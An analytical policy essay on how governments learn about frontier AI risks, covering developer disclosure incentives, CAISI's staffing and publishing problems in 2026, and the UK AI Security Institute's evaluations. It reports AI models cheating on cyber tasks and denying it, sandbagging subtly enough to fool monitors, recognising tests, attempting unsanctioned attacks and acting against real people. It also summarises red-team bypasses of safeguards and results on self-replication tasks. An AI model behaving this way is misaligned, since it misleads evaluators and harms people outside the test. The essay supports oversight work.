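Unravelling depends on an audience that is suspicious of silence, but people are often too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed good results and withheld bad ones, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least when they got no repeated feedback. In the example above, a government that always estimated 0.5 when a company stayed silent would never see a result below 0.5, even if disclosure were free. Governments can't easily learn from this mistake because they rarely find out what a silent company knew.

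The simple model can't explain why some developers publish alarming findings. Anthropic announced that Mythos could break into major operating systems, and later reported that its models had attacked real systems. OpenAI reported that an internal model had got onto the open internet and hacked other companies. The same puzzle appears in corporate finance, where managers' earnings forecasts include a lot of bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues, who found this pattern, attribute it to disclosure costs that vary by firm and that outsiders can't see. For some firms the cost is negative, so they gain by disclosing.

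Disclosing a frightening capability can benefit a developer. A model that finds previously unknown security flaws alarms a bank supervisor and impresses a customer who wants to fix such flaws. The same finding can lower a government's estimate of safety while raising an investor's estimate of the company, so a single scale from alarming to reassuring doesn't capture its effects. Announcements of dangerous capabilities are therefore weaker evidence of candour than they look. Reports of a company's own mistakes are stronger evidence, because a model that sent the police a false murder tip, for example, is unlikely to attract customers.

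Developers have other reasons to report mistakes. A developer may want a reputation for honesty so that officials believe its reassuring results later. It may fear a lawsuit if it keeps quiet. It may also expect the story to come out anyway, since another company that has been hacked has its own logs and lawyers. That last reason doesn't apply to a failure that stays inside the developer.

The example also depends on the assumption that results are evenly spread. Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can persist despite moderate costs when extremely bad results are common enough, because others then infer something so bad from silence that even a developer with poor results prefers to disclose them. A government that thought a hidden result might well be catastrophic could therefore get more disclosure than the example suggests.

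Developers also choose which tests to run. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) analyses a sender that has to pay for its evidence, and finds that it may gather less when others can see what it gathers. If everyone can see that a developer didn't test for a problem, nobody can suspect it of hiding the results. Publishing lists of companies' tests therefore removes the doubt in Dye's model, but may also lead them to run fewer tests. The obvious solution is for someone other than the developer to decide which tests it must run.

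Finally, the model assumes that the government can verify whatever the developer shows it. Wan and colleagues found that companies often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations. When nobody can check a reassuring result, the developer gains less from publishing it than the model predicts.

### When secrecy is justified

Some information would do harm if it became public. If, before anyone had repaired them, Anthropic had published the flaws that Mythos found, it would have given attackers a list of targets. It would also be harmful to publish a method of removing a model's safeguards, or the exact steps at which a model helped someone with a dangerous virus.

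This is a good argument for withholding instructions, but a weaker one for withholding how capable a model is. A bank supervisor needs to know that a model can break into a certain kind of system and roughly how reliably, but doesn't need working attack code. Disclosing capability levels still carries some risk, because it helps thieves identify which model is worth stealing. But attackers will probably find out what a released model can do by using it, so secrecy about capabilities protects the public mainly in the months before release.

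Secrecy is also easy to abuse, because outsiders can't check whether the withheld material is dangerous. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee record what a research group is withholding, why, who may see it, and when or under what condition to review the decision. This record would keep the dangerous details private but show that they exist, so a developer could no longer hide a result by pretending it never ran the test.

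Giving the information only to a government avoids some of the danger of publication, but Leicht warns that once important facts become classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make AI policy, and nobody without a clearance can contradict them. A legislature or a financial supervisor might then know less than before, even though the government as a whole knew more.

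### The dispute over automated AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to deliberately pace automated AI development. The Institute for Progress examined their case and concluded that the evidence was too uncertain to justify slowing research now, but strong enough to justify finding out more. It wants the public to have five kinds of information:

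- general capabilities and the science behind them, including how well internally deployed models do on long tasks and how much each part of training contributes to progress;
- how good models are at the work of AI research, such as coding, running experiments and deciding what to try next;
- how far each company has automated its own research, including how it divides its computing power and how often people review what the AI does;
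- how companies manage the risks of this automation, and what has gone wrong;
- the documents that set out how each company wants its models to behave.

The institute would make only the last two compulsory, along with protection for whistleblowers. It wants new law partly because neither of the main state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would have required OpenAI to disclose its internal model's hacking. For the rest, it asks employees to press their leaders for more openness and industry bodies to restore the old norm of publishing. It would exempt certain breakthroughs that foreign competitors don't yet have, and it accepts that some facts should go only to the government.

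The institute thinks commercial objections are manageable because most or all frontier developers in the United States and China probably understand the general science already. But if that were so, publishing it would do the companies little harm, and they ought to have done it by now. Either disclosure harms them more than the institute believes, or nobody thinks worse of them for staying silent.

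Both are probably true. A developer may know a fact without knowing that its rivals know it, and publication would confirm which methods deserve more money. The institute's third category, a company's own automation, is even more sensitive, but the institute argues that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the commercial harm. That is a reasonable argument for a legislator, but it gives a company little reason to disclose voluntarily. The institute hopes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, will restore the norm. Wan and colleagues scored five of the Forum's members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all five landed in the middle of their index. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

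Officials could put pressure on developers to disclose more without a new law. They could ask every developer the same few questions, such as what share of its research computing runs experiments designed by AI, and publish the names of those that declined to answer. If officials then assumed in their planning that those companies had automated more of their research than the others, companies that had automated less would have a reason to answer.

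## Why governments are slow to absorb what they are told

Even when a developer answers officials' questions in full, someone in government has to understand the answer, check it, and take it to a person who can act on it. Most of the evidence on this process comes from the United States. Agencies there struggle to hire people who can understand and check the answers, and in 2026 several offices disagreed about who should take them to decision-makers.

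### Pay and competition for staff

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) interviewed people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits for its report *Building AI Surge Capacity*. It found AI expertise in parts of the US government, such as CAISI and the national laboratories, but the teams were small and overstretched. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security. CAISI had about 30 staff in total in August 2026, according to Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*.

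LawAI thinks paying hundreds of specialists salaries that compete with industry would cost too much, and that legal ceilings on federal pay would probably prevent it anyway. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about $333,000 per employee, which has to cover computing and offices as well as salaries. Many AI experts also hold stock in their companies, and a government can't offer an equivalent.

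### Slow hiring and built-in turnover

Agencies can take months to put people to work after choosing them. The US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management launched in December 2025, recruits early-career technologists for two-year stints in federal agencies. It had taken on only 10 people by late May 2026, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

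That figure is correct but easy to misread. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that OPM had hired roughly 200 people by May, so about 19 in 20 recruits had been hired but hadn't started. The programme's main problem then was getting recruits to start work, and it has since improved a lot. About 60 people had started by June and about 500 by 17 November, half the goal for the first cohort. Since late May, the programme has added about 20 people a week. At that pace it would reach 1,000 in May 2027, 17 months after its launch.

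Officials blame old procedures for some of the delay. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said that onboarding takes a long time even when the Tech Force supplies the candidates. Pete Waterman directs FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. He wrote in a post that veterans preference, which gives former service members an advantage in federal hiring, had made recruitment difficult. FedScoop reports that the post led to Waterman being put temporarily on administrative leave. This probably discouraged other officials from describing the obstacles in public.

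The Tech Force can help an agency where nobody can read a technical report. It is less likely to supply people who can judge whether a virology test was any good, because it recruits at the start of careers. OPM's wider plans also emphasize early-career workers. Its August guidance set a goal that they make up at least 33% of hires from outside government (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

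Two-year terms also guarantee high turnover. To stay the same size, a Tech Force of 1,000 would have to recruit 500 people a year, and its average member would have been there for only a year. Some would presumably move into permanent posts, but LawAI expects the government's efforts to shrink its workforce to prevent it from hiring many AI specialists permanently.

### Clearances and conflicts of interest

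New staff may still be unable to see the most important findings, which are often classified. LawAI reports that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly held intelligence can take six months to over a year. Only US citizens can get a clearance, which excludes many of the AI experts working in America. Past drug use deters or disqualifies others, and LawAI thinks this matters especially in Silicon Valley.

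Even the government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months. If a Top Secret clearance then takes another six to twelve, the whole process takes 9 to 18 months. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon of the best models would grow 4- to 19-fold in that time. The two steps can overlap, which would shorten the wait. An expert who stays at a developer while waiting will keep up with the field, but one who leaves industry first could arrive with badly outdated knowledge. For a Tech Force engineer, a one-year wait for a clearance would use up half the two-year term.

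Conflict-of-interest rules particularly deter experts from industry. Somebody with stock options in a developer may have to sell them before advising the government about it, and may face restrictions on later work. LawAI accepts that these rules stop people from profiting from public service, but few people would want to give up their stock for a few months in government.

### Finding experts in a crisis

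LawAI wrote its report about emergencies in which the government needs outside experts within days or weeks. For example, thieves might steal a frontier model's weights, an attacker might trigger a hidden flaw in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure, or an AI agent might escape its limits and spread across networks. LawAI looked for legal routes by which agencies could bring in experts and found three promising ones, all with serious limits:

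- **Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments** let an agency share the cost of an expert with the expert's employer. For-profit companies can't take part, which rules out the frontier developers.
- **Expert and consultant appointments** are open to company employees, but the people appointed can't do work that regular agency staff already do.
- **Schedule A appointments** allow a wider range of work, but they have no way to share the cost, so an expert from industry may face a large pay cut.

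The developers would also need their best people during a crisis and might refuse to lend them. Agencies could compete with each other for the same few experts, and their hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to tell who is good.

LawAI's figures describe normal hiring, which might go faster in an emergency. Officials could waive some rules, and a worried developer might send engineers without waiting for a contract. But the government would then rely on that developer's staff to explain what had gone wrong, which is a bad position if the developer caused the problem.

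### Getting hold of current models

Officials who want to check a developer's statements, or just see what a model is like, need to be able to use one. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) blames slow government adoption of AI on convoluted procurement, old computer systems that don't work well together, strict security requirements and a shortage of technical staff. Officials also have little incentive to try new tools, because they take the blame if a tool fails and get little reward if it works.

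ChatGPT gives a rough idea of the delay. OpenAI released it to the public in November 2022 and announced ChatGPT Gov, a version that agencies could run in their existing cloud systems, 26 months later, in January 2025. This gap overstates the typical wait, since some agencies could get language models in other ways before then. But an official who had to wait for the approved version would have spent those months without experience that any member of the public could have had.

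Access is also uneven. Vaintrob reports that the Defense Department accounts for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. The civilian agencies that would write most rules for AI have much less experience buying it. However, the number of AI uses they disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. These figures are from April 2025 or earlier, and use has probably grown since.

Political disputes can also restrict access. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't remove limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Gold reports that a federal court ruled against the designation in August and that a related case is still pending. For several months, the department with the most AI contracts officially treated one of the leading developers as a risk, while the White House worked closely with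 the same company.

### Who was responsible for AI testing in 2026?

An agency with good staff and current models can still fail to get its findings to the right people. CAISI had that problem for much of 2026.

On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that gave it early access to their models. Gold's sources say the White House had the announcement deleted a few days later because it would conflict with an executive order President Trump was planning to sign. They also say the White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and stay out of interagency meetings.

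Trump signed the order in early June. According to Defense One, it directed the NSA to decide, in consultation with other agencies, which models count as "covered frontier models". The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

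The evidence for these reports varies:

- **The pause in publishing** is the best supported. The Journal and CNN reported it separately, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, found in November that CAISI still wasn't publishing.
- **The deleted announcement** rests on CNN's anonymous sources, but their account is specific and fits with the pause that followed.
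- **The ban on interagency meetings** is the least certain. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep working with other agencies, and Gold also reports that the NSA already works with it. Perhaps CAISI's testers could still help colleagues elsewhere with technical work but couldn't attend meetings about policy. The restrictions may also have tightened over the summer.

If the ban was as broad as CNN's sources describe, a CAISI tester who found that a new model could break into hospital networks could have told superiors at Commerce, but couldn't have told the Department of Homeland Security in a meeting. Public reports were paused too, so the department couldn't have read about it in one either.

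CAISI also kept losing its directors. Collin Burns, the first of the year, lasted less than a week in April. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) cites a Washington Post report that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. If that is right, it adds to the hiring problem, since the people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for a developer.

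The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody gave a public reason, so connecting the resignation to the restrictions would be a guess. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, NIST, became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. Cairncross was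 also one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. The restrictions may therefore have come partly from people already helping to run it, rather than from outside rivals.

A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with Commerce. The move could well get CAISI's findings to the president's advisers faster. Supporters of closer ties also told ABC News that CAISI might gain prominence and money. Critics worried that officials could soften its findings to please the AI industry. Both could happen, and outsiders can't tell how often while CAISI publishes nothing.

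It also remained unclear who was in charge overall. Many of the people Gold spoke to in the summer didn't know who had the final say, and AI companies were unsure which models the government would review. In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. Commerce, the Treasury, the Pentagon and two White House offices were already involved, so at least six parts of the government then had some responsibility for AI oversight.

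### The case for keeping assessments secret

The security argument for the pause is worth taking seriously, because a public report that compares how much help different models give attackers also shows them which one to use. According to Gizmodo, the instruction to stop publishing came as officials grew more worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

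Tests that draw on classified knowledge are even harder to publish. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only the government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model contains classified information and might reveal it. If CAISI published which of a model's answers about weapons were correct, it would confirm classified information.

As with developers' own secrecy, this justifies withholding the test questions and scores, but not complete silence. CAISI could say which models it tested, what kinds of danger it tested for, and what it concluded in general, without helping anyone build a weapon. ABC News compares this with car safety, where government researchers crash the cars and publish the data.

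The pause has also outlasted the reason officials gave for it, which was that CAISI should stop while the government carried out the June order. The White House finalised its framework for testing models in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), but CAISI was still silent three months later. The framework was also secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

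This also hurts state regulators, foreign governments and most congressional staff, who have no easy way to get CAISI's private findings. Its public reports were their best source. In August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

### Proposed repairs

Special pay scales are probably the simplest fix. Vaintrob recommends raising salaries for skilled technical staff to levels competitive with industry. This would be very expensive across the whole government, but a testing institute needs only dozens of people. Paying 30 employees an extra $200,000 each would cost $6 million a year. That is more than half of a $10 million budget, but only about a thousandth of what the federal government awarded in AI contracts and grants in 2024. Congress would have to lift the pay ceilings as well as provide the money.

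LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps, the only one of its six proposals that it thinks might be enough alone. The government would vet and clear technical experts in advance, train them together regularly, and call them up in an emergency. They would get pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. This would get the slow steps done before an emergency. Conflicts of interest would remain, because many of the best reservists would work for the developers they might have to investigate. The corps would need enough members from universities and nonprofits to handle a case without staff from the company involved.

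LawAI also suggests **paying experts a retainer** through existing contractors, so they are available immediately. This would be quicker to arrange than a corps, though LawAI doubts it would cover every kind of expertise. An even cheaper option would be for agencies to list the AI experts they already employ and their clearances.

**Faster clearances** would help both permanent staff and reservists. LawAI proposes more investigators, wider use of interim clearances, and rules under which one agency accepts another's checks. It also proposes that agencies look less far back into the past drug use of people whose skills they badly need. Agencies could also shorten the queue by classifying less. If CAISI wrote an unclassified summary of each assessment, many officials could use the findings without a clearance.

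None of this would have settled who was in charge of AI testing in 2026. A president can do that quickly by naming one office to receive findings and listing who must be told of them within a set number of days.

### Would officials understand AI better if they used it?

Advocates of greater AI use in government often argue that officials who don't use AI misjudge it. Vaintrob argues more broadly that agencies need AI to keep up with the problems it will cause, and need to adopt it gradually to avoid rushed, unsafe adoption in a crisis. Vaintrob also recommends letting staff build expertise by experimenting with low-risk uses, and cites surveys in which public-sector professionals report using AI less than most Americans do. These surveys are evidence of low use, but they don't show that people who use AI less have worse judgment about it.

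The claim is plausible for ordinary abilities. Somebody who last tried a chatbot in 2023 and saw it invent a court case may not realise how much has changed. An hour with a current model would correct that faster than a briefing. Regular users also see the failures, which makes it harder for a salesperson to mislead them.

It is much less plausible that officials will learn about a model's dangerous abilities by using it. An official who drafts letters with a model learns nothing about whether it can hack into a power station, and its safeguards would probably stop the official from finding out. The Fed and the Treasury warned the banks about Mythos when the Fed, at least, had no access to it. To give that warning, they needed a credible account of what others had found.

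Using AI can also mislead officials. If procurement is slow, they will form their impressions from an old model, and may be too confident in them because they've seen it for themselves. Vaintrob also warns that agencies that depend on a company's products may find it harder to oversee that company.

An agency could test the claim cheaply by giving a random half of its policy staff a current model for three months, then asking all of them to predict which of 50 tasks the next model will complete. If those given the model predict no better than the rest, the agency would learn more by spending the money on evaluators.

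## Government institutes that test models themselves

Britain has gone further than most governments in hiring its own evaluators. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to set up what became the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's technology department had one AI researcher, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Eleven months later AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, and it now has over 100.

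### How AISI grew

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, traces AISI to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak recalls that the pace surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, where 11 countries and the leading developers also agreed to work together on safety evaluations. By early 2024, AISI had tested its first frontier model before release.

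The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, which it shares with academics, and says it can mobilise over £15 million in research grants. The Star reports funding of £360 million, presumably a total over several years, since it would last five and a half years at the current rate.

AISI has recruited the kind of people US agencies struggle to attract, on salaries that are high for a government but low for the industry. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up pay packages worth millions. The chance to test unreleased models from several companies, which no single developer can offer, probably helps AISI recruit them.

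Hogarth, now AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. To avoid a conflict of interest, he sold his stake after joining AISI. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked as though it could soon be worth $900 billion.

AISI's most widely useful product may be Inspect, a free software library for running evaluations, which it released in May 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them, and a scoring method. Inspect then runs the model and records what it did. Anyone with access to the same model and tasks can repeat the test.

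### From access to a briefing

AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Before testing one, it has to agree with the developer on which version it will get, for how long, and which safeguards the developer will switch off so that refusals don't hide the model's abilities.

AISI concentrates its tests on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, models that escape human control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society such as political persuasion. It also adds tests in response to incidents. After models from several companies attacked real systems during security tests in 2026, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour before OpenAI released it. In simulations, the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

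Automated tests are the easiest to repeat, and AISI typically gives a model each task 10 times. Some tasks are questions whose answers another model can mark. In others, the model works as an agent inside a simulated computer network. To learn whether a model helps people, AISI runs uplift studies, which compare how well one group does with the model and another does with only ordinary resources, such as the internet.

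A separate team tests safeguards by posing as attackers. It tells the developer what it found, and the developer tries to fix the problem and reports back. The team's leader, Xander Davies, said developers work with AISI this way to strengthen their systems.

An institute's findings also have to reach ministers. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI), is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so a finding can reach the head of government through one person, though this route depends on who holds the job. AISI also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on protecting their systems. Until December 2025, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies rather than with the public, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

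### Chemistry and biology

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. For one test, AISI wrote two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions, one in chemistry and one in biology, covering topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Experts, mostly with PhDs in relevant fields, scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024. By 2025, the best model scored roughly 61% in biology, about 1.6 times the experts' score.

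Models have also become better than experts at working out why an experiment failed. On AISI's troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% and the best models scored about 83%. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions that included the kind of photographs a beginner might send when stuck.

High scores on test questions don't prove that a model can help someone who lacks training, so AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for a virology task. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of their success rates is smaller. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the same odds ratio would mean that about 54% of the AI group had, which is 2.7 times the rate.

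AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of the AI-written protocols were feasible. It also found that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. This correlation is limited evidence that the extra consultation helped, because determined people may both ask more questions and take more care.

In 2025, the models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but still struggled to put a whole one together. From the results as a whole, a biosecurity official can conclude that a lack of expertise now protects the public less than it did in 2023. The official can learn much less from them about how many people would try to make a weapon, or whether those people could get the materials.

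### Cyberattacks and the Mythos evaluation

AISI's simpler cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of the tasks AISI rates as apprentice level. Two years later, the best models completed about half, and one model had completed some expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience.

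Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks in April 2026, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. METR took 31 days to publish a quite different measurement.

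Each of these challenges tests a single skill, but a real attack has many steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for models to attack. One range, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to do so.

| Range | Model and date of results | Complete solutions |
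|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| | Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (well-defended company) | GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 finished runs |
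| | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If every attempt has the same chance of success, 3 successes in 10 attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise to 6 in 10 could be luck. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts partial progress. In April, Mythos averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

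AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos could attack a small, weakly defended company network once it had got inside. It couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target, because The Last Ones had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model.

AISI took five months to design, build and secure a cyber range called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted weakness for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

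Luck can't explain the results this time, because 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. OpenAI had switched off the cyber safeguards for the test, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so ordinary customers shouldn't be able to get the same performance.

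AISI has had trouble predicting this progress. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks models can complete more than doubles in the time it takes to build a range like Zero Energy.

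### Safeguards and human control

AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested, and in each case obtained answers to a wide range of forbidden requests. But some systems' safeguards now take much longer to bypass. In a biological misuse test, an AISI expert needed about 10 minutes to bypass the safeguards of one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A novice would probably need far longer.

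Safeguards don't automatically improve as models become more capable. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI found that resistance depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into its defences, and that a model can be well protected against biological misuse but poorly against other kinds. A regulator therefore can't infer much about one company's safeguards from a test of another's.

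To assess the risk of losing control of AI, AISI tested models on 11 simplified versions of tasks they would need to complete to copy themselves across the internet. The best model in early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, but by the summer of 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. They did better at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, than at installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and saw no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously. It made that judgement in 2025, before the jump in cyber abilities, so it may no longer hold.

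### CAISI on an eighth of the money

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of AISI's, as ABC News points out. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* puts CAISI's staff at "fewer than 200", which is true but misleading, since it had only about 30 people in August. The Institute for Progress wants to increase the staff to 184.

Even so, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models, according to a Commerce Department figure reported by Tom's Hardware. Companies often send CAISI versions with weaker safeguards so it can test whether the models would help with biological weapons, automate cyberattacks, or act on their own in ways that would be hard to control. Like AISI, it depends on companies volunteering their models and can't block a release.

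CAISI's 40 evaluations can't be compared directly with AISI's 30-odd models, because an evaluation could mean running a set of questions overnight or watching a model attack a network that took five months to build. AISI publishes enough about its designs and results for outsiders to tell the difference. Since CAISI stopped publishing in June, outsiders have had little except the count to judge its work by. CAISI's access to classified data does give it an advantage in testing for weapons risks.

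The Institute for Progress proposes that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. With 184 staff, that would be about $457,000 per person, compared with $333,000 now. The total is three times what NIST plans for 2027 and roughly equal to AISI's £66 million (about $88 million). Another think tank, the America First Policy Institute, suggested $50–100 million, so the idea has some support on the right.

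The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI's independence matters more than its size. It wants CAISI to have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official, organise outside evaluators, and advise on export controls for AI. It would also let CAISI sign contracts with developers to support their safety and security work, for instance by paying for computing power. These contracts could compromise CAISI's judgement, because an institute that funds a company's safety work has a reason to conclude that the work succeeded.

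A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The company may prefer one competent federal tester to a mixture of state regulators, or may want somebody credible to confirm its results.

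### What a test can miss

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from 10 to 13 November. That is a short time to find out the most a model can do, which depends partly on the software and instructions around it. AISI once spent two weeks improving this setup for a single model. The model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it could match the older setup's performance while processing about 13% as much text. After a model's release, criminals or a foreign intelligence service could spend months improving the setup.

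Some tests also take a long time to run. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, so testers with a four-day window could run many attempts at once but only about two rounds. If the first round revealed a fault in the range, they could repeat the round only once.

For these reasons, a failed test is weak evidence that a model is safe. Mythos failed on Cooling Tower in April, but it got stuck on ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version solved the whole range.

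Success is usually better evidence than failure, but testers have to check how the model achieved it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. If nobody checks the record of what a model did, its score could therefore be too high as well as too low.

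Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and AISI worries that they might sandbag, or deliberately do worse than they could. It found that models can sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors, but by late 2025 it hadn't caught one doing so unprompted. AISI tried one detection method that examines a model's answers and written reasoning, and another that examines its internal activity. The second worked well on small models, but both became less accurate when a larger model had a more complex task, so AISI may have missed any unprompted sandbagging that occurred.

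Models' ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has the ability to do so whether or not it recognises that the network is fake. But a model that recognises a test might refrain from attacking an outside company during the test and still attack one outside it. A clean result in GPT-6 Astra's simulations would therefore have been weaker evidence of safe behaviour than the bad result was of unsafe behaviour.

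AISI also doesn't have all the access it would like. The Star reports that AISI's researchers get no information about how the top models are trained, whereas AISI says companies give it privileged access to their "development approaches". Both could be true if companies explain some of their safety methods but keep the training secret. Without training details, AISI would find it hard to tell whether a model behaves well in general or has learned to do well on a particular kind of test.

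Developers can also stop sharing models with these institutes. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that both companies might keep new models from AISI, although OpenAI did provide GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. A government's tests can also do harm. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people, and that it resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

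### Have the findings changed anything?

The best evidence that AISI's testing has an effect comes from safeguards. Developers receive AISI's results and try to fix the flaws, sometimes before releasing the model. It's unclear how much AISI contributed to the improvement from 10 minutes to seven hours, since companies were adding new layers of protection anyway.

There's much less evidence that testing affects releases. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos when AISI published its evaluation. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within days of AISI's test. OpenAI itself rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI's results supported that rating. None of the evaluations described here visibly stopped or delayed a release. Private advice may have changed some decisions, but neither the companies nor AISI have much reason to publicise a release that nearly went wrong.

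AISI's confirmation of the rating was still useful because a developer can gain from exaggerating what its model can do, and the test meant the British government no longer had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

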